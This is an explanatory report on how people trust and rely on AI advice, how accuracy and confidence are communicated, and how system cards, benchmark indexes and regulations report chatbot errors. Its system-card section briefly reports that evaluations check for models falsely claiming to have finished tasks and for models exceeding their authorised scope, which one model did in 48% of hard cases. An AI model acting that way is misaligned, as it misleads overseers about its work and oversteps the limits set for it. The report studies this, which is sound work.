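Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a chatbot is competent, while reliance is behaviour, such as taking the dose it suggests. They often occur together, but someone can distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice because there is nobody else to ask.

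A person can trust an AI system, or rely on it, whether its advice is correct or incorrect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

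Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right, and three people use it in different ways.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Rejects 20 answers, mostly wrong ones | 75 | 15 | 90 |

If a warning makes someone who accepted every answer start rejecting answers at random, it lowers their trust but causes 12 more mistakes. A researcher who measured only trust would probably conclude that the warning worked.

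Counting correct decisions can mislead too, because people can raise their score just by accepting more of an AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. They followed the system more often but were no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. Accepting all of its advice would have scored 75%. Researchers therefore need to report both how much right advice people accepted and how much wrong advice they rejected.

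### Accuracy figures for a whole system

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three preregistered experiments that provide the best evidence that an accuracy figure changes behaviour. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their own.

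In the main experiment, 1,994 people did this 40 times. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier daters. The researchers had built four models with these accuracies and chosen 40 cases on which all four agreed, so everyone saw the same predictions and only what they were told about accuracy differed.

People followed the model more often when they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate, but figures of 60% and 70% had no clear effect compared with no figure. Even the effect of the high figures was modest. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it. A ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

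After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them. From then on, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction. In another experiment, with 757 people, a claim of 90% accuracy led people to follow the model more than a claim of 60% did, even after they had seen it get every prediction right. When people had seen it get 55% right, the experiment detected no difference between the effects of the two claims. The remaining experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that the accuracy people observed affected how often they followed the model, whatever figure they had read.

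Experience can therefore weaken the effect of a misleading accuracy claim, but these participants got unusually clear feedback, since a screen showed them the model's score. They may also have given that score too much weight. A score of 16 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a large earlier test could well be the better guide to the model's accuracy.

False claims had little effect in a smaller experiment. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked people to spot computer-generated faces with the help of an AI detector, and gave some of them a false accuracy figure (*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*). People using a detector that was 60% accurate agreed with it on 55.7% of faces when told the true figure and 59.6% when told it was 90% accurate. People using a detector that was 90% accurate agreed with it on 65.4%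 of faces when told the true figure and 62.4% when told it was 60% accurate. With about 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size. But people who knew that their detector was 90% accurate got only 65% of the faces right, when they could have got about 90% by copying it.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) examines whether people make poor use of accuracy figures because they don't understand them. In the study, 281 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, a second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure with a comparison to the five-day weather forecast, a Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

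Neither the accuracy figure nor the comparisons used to explain it significantly changed how often people followed the system. The comparisons seem to have made decisions somewhat worse. People who read one made the right decision 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the figure and 54% for those who saw neither. The system was right on seven of the ten loan applications. A follow-up study, in which 248 people each saw several comparisons, also found no improvement in appropriate reliance. Some participants judged the system by their opinion of what it was compared to. One distrusted the AI because they distrusted weather forecasts. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own skill at judging loans, which would explain why a clearer figure didn't help, but they did not test this directly.

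These results are consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where a figure of 70% also had no clear effect. Accuracy claims may influence people only when the claimed accuracy is high, and companies tend to advertise high figures, such as Workado's 98%.

### Learning from experience with a chatbot

The systems in those experiments only gave predictions, but a chatbot can also argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice how accurate a chatbot is when they aren't given an accuracy figure. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They then measured whether it could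 persuade the participant in the fifth.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the assistant's record made no difference.

The questions were unusually hard. Students choosing between two options in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People might notice a chatbot's errors more easily on subjects they know well, but they often use one because they don't know the answer, and many never find out whether the answer they got was right.

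People can also misjudge a system while correcting its mistakes. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) describe an experiment with a program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Participants who had to adjust the boxes thought the program was less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed the same.

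*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding people for accuracy only partly brought those answers back.

### Confidence shown with each answer

An overall accuracy figure can't tell a user which answers to doubt. A well-calibrated confidence score next to each answer could help.

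Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI model was right 75% of the time. When they could see the model's confidence, they followed it more often on cases where its confidence was above 80%.

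Participants who saw the model's confidence scores made final predictions that were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores. In high-confidence cases, they had usually agreed with the model already. In low-confidence cases, their own judgement was no better than the model's, because the same cases were hard for both. A confidence score may therefore help only when the user has a better source to consult, such as a document or a colleague.

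Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also used a speed-dating task and showed people both the model's overall accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think the model was more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed its predictions. The stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed both did. Rechkemmer and Yin compared models that were generally more or less confident, while Zhang and colleagues' census experiment compared confident and unconfident predictions from the same model, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

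Badly calibrated confidence scores can do harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The system displayed an average confidence of 60% to one group, 70% to another and 80% to the rest.

In one experiment, an AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. The gain was only 7.2 points when the AI was overconfident, because people accepted more wrong advice, and 6.5 points when it was underconfident, because they rejected more correct advice. Only about a quarter of the people who used the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

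The researchers repeated the experiment with 126 other people, this time telling them whether the AI was over- or underconfident and giving them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI learned that its confidence scores were too high, but not which answers were wrong. They accepted less wrong advice than people in the first experiment but also rejected more right advice, so they did no better overall.

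How an AI system displays its confidence also affects people's choices. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails from a list that an AI system had ranked. Some saw the system's confidence in each reply as a decimal and others saw it as a traffic light. When the system gave a wrong reply a score of 0.50 and the right one 0.24, people did better with decimals, perhaps because the light was yellow for the wrong reply and red for the right one. When the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, both lights were yellow and people did better with the lights. Two emails are too few to show which display is better in general.

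### How accurate people think chatbot answers are

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so people judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read AI models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and they were more confident in longer explanations even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers had the models word their explanations to match their internal confidence, for example by expressing uncertainty, people estimated the models' accuracy better and were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects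 What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), that people rely less on AI models that express uncertainty.

The overestimate may be a different size in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who based their estimates on experience with easier questions would have guessed too high for that reason alone. The models are also old. The finding about length is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it comes from comparing short and long explanations of the same kinds of answers.

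### "AI can make mistakes"

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a short disclaimer like "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that compared this sentence with more detailed information about risks. The participants were 500 American adults.

The researchers showed 116 participants only the disclaimer, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly and gave an example of a chatbot conversation about health, with a note on what was wrong with the reply. Some people got cards about AI risks in general, and others got cards about the risks of using AI for health. Two of the four card groups also read about how AI models work, for instance that they generate text from probabilities and that their sources can be hard to trace.

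Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Finally, they answered questions about their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

Average trust was 3.13 on a five-point scale among people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45). Roughly two-thirds of the people who read the cards therefore trusted AI less than the average person who hadn't, compared with the half expected if the cards had no effect. Health-specific cards lowered trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

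But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

The researchers also asked how comfortable people would feel using AI and using web search for five kinds of task. The cards reduced people's preference for AI more clearly on some tasks than on others.

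| Task | Change in preference for AI over search (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing an impairment or condition | −0.30 | Yes |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | Borderline |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | No |

For companionship, people preferred AI over search, whether or not they had read the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the main risk in the first two tasks is a factual error, while people who want company value an immediate reply without judgement.

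The effect also depended on what people already knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident in deciding when to use it. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew little, and increased confidence only among those who knew more. The researchers ran at least ten of these exploratory analyses. The result for confidence (*p* = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for that many tests, but the one for trust (*p* = 0.033) would not.

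The experiment can't show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because every group saw some kind of warning. It also doesn't show that the cards improved anyone's decisions, because participants reported their attitudes but never had to decide whether to follow an answer. They reported those attitudes in one sitting, shortly after some of them had read a series of bad chatbot replies. People can also be confident in bad decisions, and if those who know least are the most confident, some of them should probably be less confident.

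No participant saw an error rate either, so nobody can tell whether 2.73 was a more suitable level of trust than 3.13. Zhou and colleagues argue that a general-purpose chatbot's risk of harm can't be reliably quantified, because people can ask it anything. Their argument is reasonable for harm, but developers can measure error rates on particular kinds of questions.

### Trust labels and certificates

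Labels and certificates are meant to spare people from judging an AI system themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite one study in which labels calling an AI system trustworthy increased people's trust, acceptance and intention to use it. In another, certificates made people less vigilant and raised their trust before they had used the system. The effects depended on people's knowledge of AI and their experience using the system.

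Users benefit from being less vigilant if the certificate covers the errors they would otherwise look for. A certificate for data security doesn't cover wrong answers, and a marketer would learn little about a text detector from a certificate based on a test of research abstracts. A user who sees only a badge can't tell what the certifier examined, and may stop checking answers that nobody has tested.

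### From informing people to helping them decide

Readers of a reliability report need to know which answers to check and how to check them. The electricity supplier could follow its error rate for disputed bills with an instruction: "Compare the chatbot's answer with your meter reading, or ask for an employee." A customer can act on that more easily than on "91% accurate" or "AI can make mistakes". Research on other risks supports adding the instruction. A meta-analysis of 127 papers, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond.

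Researchers don't yet know whether such a report would improve people's decisions about AI, but they have tested some related measures. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which researchers described an AI system's typical failures to users and measured how many errors the users caught. It lists another in which they compared disclaimers, highlighting and advice that only implied the answer. According to Zhou and colleagues, measures like those in the second experiment can reduce over-reliance, but the effects vary between tasks and users. Jones and colleagues say no study of persuasion by AI models has systematically varied how accurate people are told the model is.

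None of these experiments compares how different reliability reports for the same chatbot affect what people do with its answers. Researchers could randomly give people no report, a single accuracy figure, error rates for each type of question, or those rates with instructions for checking answers. Everyone would then see the same answers, some of them wrong, and could take time to check any of them. The researchers would count the right answers people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, and record how long people spent checking. They should not reveal the correct answers during the test, because people who use a chatbot at home are rarely told which answers are correct.

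## What developers and evaluators publish and what regulators require

People already have to choose AI systems using existing reliability reports, though nobody has yet tested which kind helps them most. Most of these reports come from developers, who usually publish a short announcement for the public and a long technical document for specialists. The two can give quite different impressions of the same model.

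### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained AI model come with a "model card", a short document describing what the model is for, how its makers tested it and where it may fail. They wanted separate results for different groups of people and conditions of use, because a model with good average results can still work badly for a particular group.

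Many developers publish model cards with sections missing. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. Developers most often completed the section on training, and most often left out those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

When they release a model, the largest developers now publish its test results in much longer documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. The card is more than 200 pages long, and its results on factual errors take up less than two pages.

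Those pages are better than a bare accuracy figure. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, the difficult test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and counted declined answers separately. The model's net score was 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. These results are on page 122, but the executive summary also explains in plain language that the newer model guesses more.

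The net score alone would not show that change. A model that gets 60% of questions right and 3% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 78% right and 21% wrong. Anthropic therefore also provides a chart of right, wrong and declined answers.

The factual test doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones. Another part of the card, an automated audit, does take severity into account. Two AI investigators each put the model through about 2,100 scenarios, and the audit scored it on behaviours such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. But a lower score can mean the behaviour was either rarer or milder, so readers can't tell from it how often serious failures occur.

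### What Anthropic's product page leaves out

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with the models' achievements in testing, including solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. The new system card has a section on honesty, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

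Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results on 14 benchmarks, from coding to robotics. None of the results is a rate of factual errors or declined answers, and none has a margin of error. The page refers readers to the system card for safety results and test methods.

| | September system card, factual test | November product page |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | One overall result for 41 topics | A separate score for each of 14 benchmarks |
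| Declined answers | Counted separately | Not given |
| Severity of errors | Not given | Not given |
| Repeated runs | Not given for factual questions | Not given |
| Uncertainty | Error bars | None |
| Comparison | Earlier Claude models | Earlier Claude models and rivals |
| Plain-language summary | Yes, including the rise in wrong answers | Yes, of the model's strengths |

The product page includes some useful details in small print. Most scores are for the model's highest effort setting, which may be slower and more expensive than the one a customer uses. On a cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but according to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks. The 15-point gap may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the models. Three of the 14 rows give scores only for Mythos 5.2, which most customers can't use.

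In one row of the table, the ranking changes with the scoring method. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a list of criteria. On Elo ratings, which are usually calculated from head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 leads 1800 to 1785. An advertisement for either model could truthfully call it the better one. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and many customers will find that advice more useful than the table.

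### How OpenAI reports factual errors

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none specifically on factual errors.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also disclosed that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. People who read only a headline about the 5.5 points would not know that the two scores cover slightly different sets of tasks.

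OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the previous model, has a roughly one-page chapter on hallucinations. The chapter's only subsection covers the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update to the GPT-6 family, has the same subsection.

Flagged conversations cover things people actually ask, but they are a poor basis for an overall error rate because users flag only the errors they notice. If the conversations come from an older model's failures, the test will also tend to favour the new model, as explained in the discussion of "half the errors".

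OpenAI has often announced its progress on factual errors as a relative change, which does not show how often the new model is wrong. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on prompts about medicine, law and finance. It made 37.3% fewer on difficult conversations that users had flagged.

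Sometimes the absolute figures are in the system card. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, it said that errors were 30% less frequent than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, according to AI News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had a section on hallucinations, and Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives these rates from it:

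| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were wrong | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

The rates reported by Aigazine, a minor news site, show how much freedom a developer has in choosing a headline figure, if the site copied them correctly. The new model made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 and gave 34% fewer responses with a major error. The second reduction is only 21% when measured against GPT-5, which had done better than GPT-5.1. Users would probably learn most from being told that about 6 responses in 100 contained a major error, down from about 9 with GPT-5.1. This is also one of the few published figures that separate major errors from minor ones.

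Absolute percentages also need the number of cases beside them. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The comparison doesn't include the number of cases, so readers can't use the rule of three to estimate how high GPT-6 Astra's true rate could be.

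OpenAI's technical documents can be more careful than this. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with a curve showing how performance changes with the amount of reasoning. It also warned that results for older models may differ slightly from those in earlier cards, because it had tested more recent versions of them. People who track progress by copying one number from each card may therefore see small changes unrelated to the new model.

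In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a figure that doesn't separate wrong answers from declined ones.

To their credit, developers also correct their cards after publication, but the corrections rarely reach people who read only the announcement. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the published tests.

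### Uncertainty in AI cards

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, compare AI reporting with risk science, the field that grew out of work on dangers such as nuclear accidents. In that field, a description of a risk has to cover how bad the consequences could be and how uncertain they are. The researchers reviewed studies of whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. Only one of 21 common fairness measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time the studies reported results without estimating how much those results might vary.

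Leaving out how much a result varies can change a decision. US practice often treats a hiring tool as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a test puts this ratio at 85%. An employer who sees only that figure can't tell how often the ratio will fall below 80%. If the ratio varies between hiring rounds with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will fall below 80% in about 16% of rounds. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it will do so in about 31%.

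Wilson and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI impact cards, which other researchers have designed to summarise a system's risks for the public and decision-makers. Several of these cards have a space for risk but give little guidance on how to describe it. One design, based on the EU AI Act, covers likelihood and severity but includes little about how uncertain either is.

The researchers propose an "AI Risk Report Card" and recommend that assessors state how strong the knowledge behind each estimate is. An assessor with limited evidence might put the chance of false information between 25% and 50%, instead of at exactly 40%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether readers understand the new card better than existing ones. Their review covered only hiring, so the 75% may not hold for other kinds of AI evaluation.

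A few published assessments already work this way. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed how much AI research the model could do. In its summary, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and explained that this judgment rested mainly on one test and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate such research but thought it unlikely. It also disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. These details help readers judge how independent the assessment was.

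### What a composite index can tell a buyer

Many buyers never read system cards and rely instead on rankings by outside evaluators. The best known is probably the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one number. Version 4.0, from January 2026, used ten benchmarks in four groups (agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability), and each group had a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks as models improve, so scores from different versions can't be compared.

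A composite is a weighted average, so it has the same weakness as an overall accuracy figure. The shares of each task type come from the evaluator and will rarely match a buyer's own. Take two invented models and an index with four equally weighted groups:

| | Agent tasks | Coding | Science | General | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 65 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 65 |

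The electricity supplier wants a chatbot that follows instructions and gets facts right, so it should probably choose Model B, while a software company should choose Model A. Neither could learn this from the index. A model that gained 20 points in coding and lost 16 in general ability would move up the ranking even though it had become worse for the supplier.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model an index score of 65, the highest of 74 models, against a median of 40 for comparable models. The index can mix accuracy with scores that subtract points for errors and with ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so the score doesn't mean that the model is right 65% of the time, though a reader could take it that way.

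The same page reports cost and speed, which may matter more to a buyer than a few points on the intelligence score. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in the index, the highest cost among the 73 models with a cost figure. That is too slow and expensive for a customer-service chatbot, and the model might not score 65 at a lower setting. The score also applies to the model with its default fallback, so another model may have done some of the work.

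An index is most useful for drawing up a shortlist of models. A model that scores 65 is very likely to be more capable on most tasks than one that scores 40, because the choice of weights alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Buyers can infer little from a gap of one or two points, and they still have to test each shortlisted model on their own questions.

### Full Fact's daily test of chatbots

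Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a benchmark meant for the public. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact-checkers and data scientists asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. People, rather than another AI model, graded the answers against five criteria:

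- Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency covers whether the chatbot cites good sources, separates fact from opinion, and admits uncertainty and limitations.
- Timeliness covers whether the information is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency covers whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
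- Civic responsibility covers whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. They named their sources inconsistently. In a handful of cases their answers changed clearly over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

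These findings are more useful to a British user than an accuracy figure because they show what to check. Someone in Scotland who asks about a benefit now knows to make sure that the answer applies to Scotland and gives this year's rate.

Asking the questions every day is the most unusual part of the design. If a chatbot gets one question wrong on one day in ten, at random, a single day's test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a test on 70 days will almost certainly find it. Most benchmark scores come from a much shorter period, so they can't show whether the chatbot's accuracy on a question varies from day to day.

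Repeating the questions doesn't make up for having so few. Each chatbot was asked roughly 1,540 times about only 22 things. If it got 20 of them right, its accuracy would be 91%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points as an estimate for similar questions. The questions also concentrate on British public life. The five criteria don't include the severity of errors, although Full Fact points out that outdated information matters more when it affects someone's rights or entitlements.

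The choice of questions affects the results. In an August 2026 analysis separate from its benchmark, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, even after the charity had published corrections. Full Fact has published the benchmark's questions, model answers and analysis, so critics can check both the choice of questions and the grading. It plans further reports over the next year.

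### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can require developers to disclose information about systems it classes as high-risk, a power that neither Full Fact nor Artificial Analysis has. These systems include AI used to select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or mark exams, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare in the instructions for use the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people.

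The requirement to describe circumstances that affect accuracy could prevent some of the problems in earlier sections. If a text detector tested only on research abstracts were a high-risk system, the company selling it would have to warn customers that its accuracy might not hold for marketing copy. But the Act lets providers choose the metric, so a provider could declare 98% accuracy for a detector without giving its positive predictive value. The two articles also don't require results by task type or severity of error.

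The instructions are for the organisations that use a system, such as an employer, not the job applicants it assesses. The public can still get some of this information through a public database set up under the Act, where providers must register most high-risk systems outside regulated products and include the electronic instructions. The database excludes the instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, so people stopped because of a facial recognition alert could not look up the system's declared accuracy there.

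These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. Under those dates, no provider would have to declare an accuracy level before December 2027.

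Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build products on the models, but they don't have to tell the public how often a model is wrong. The rules Anthropic says its safety framework is meant to satisfy include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Both mainly address very large-scale harm, which may partly explain why system cards give much more space to biological weapons than to factual errors.

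### Medical AI in the United States

The most detailed performance reporting requirements apply to some medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets conditions for each type of device, and section 892.2080 of its regulations covers software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The labelling must summarise the test methods, the data and the diagnostic accuracy, and give results with a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. It must also break results down by relevant factors, such as disease stage or scanner make, and describe situations where the software may fail.

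That comes close to requiring results by task type, although it doesn't require the maker to grade errors by severity. The labelling is written for radiologists. Patients can find FDA summaries of many authorised devices online, but these are technical and vary in how much test data they include. A non-binding draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices consider adding a model card with performance results and limitations.

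The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from being regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA advises makers of this software to describe its data and validation in plain language, but doesn't check their accuracy figures before sale. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

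A separate federal rule covers predictive tools supplied with certified electronic health records. From January 2025, it required developers to let the hospitals and clinicians using each tool see information about it, including how valid and fair its predictions had been in tests. The rule gives patients no right to see this information. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement.

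### Evidence for advertising claims

Most AI products are neither medical devices nor high-risk systems, so in the United States general advertising law is the main rule on their accuracy figures. The Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy statement on substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, as in "tests prove" or "98% accurate in independent trials", the advertiser must have at least that much evidence.

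Otherwise, the amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the type of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A false claim about a medical chatbot can do more harm than one about a tool for naming pets, so it normally needs stronger support. Advertisers are also responsible for what reasonable consumers take a claim to mean. The students' test supported "98% accurate" for academic abstracts, but Workado's customers would have thought the figure applied to their own texts.

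The law requires a company to have evidence for its claims but doesn't normally require it to publish that evidence. Regulators usually ask to see it only after the company has made the claim, and often after years of sales. State laws work similarly. Pieces Technologies had to explain its metrics to customers only because it settled with Texas.

| Rule | Who gets the performance information | Results by task type? | Results by severity? |
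|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Organisations that use the system, and often the public through a database | No, but by group of people where appropriate | No |
| FDA rule on software that prioritises scans | Radiologists and hospitals | Yes, by factors such as disease stage and equipment | No |
| US rule on predictive tools in health records | Hospitals and clinicians | No | No |
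| US advertising law | Regulators, if they ask | Only if the claim needs it | Only if the claim needs it |

Only the last of these rules would apply to the electricity supplier's customer-service chatbot. If the supplier advertises the chatbot as 91% accurate, it must have evidence for the claim, but a customer disputing a bill has no right to see the 60% figure.

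## Better reliability reports and the objections to them

The electricity supplier could tell customers about the 60% figure without being legally required to. It could publish the figure in a table, a one-page summary, a calculator, a star rating or some combination of these. Researchers have tested some of these designs on readers, but mostly with information about medicines, so the case for using them with AI is partly inference.

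### Results by task type

The simplest design is a table with one row for each type of task, so readers can look up the one they need. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) do something similar for public benchmark results. Their website traces a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the particular set of problems, the scoring rule and the organisation that reported it. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, ten of whom discussed the detail that a single score leaves out. Interviews can show that people want a breakdown, but not that it helps them make better decisions.

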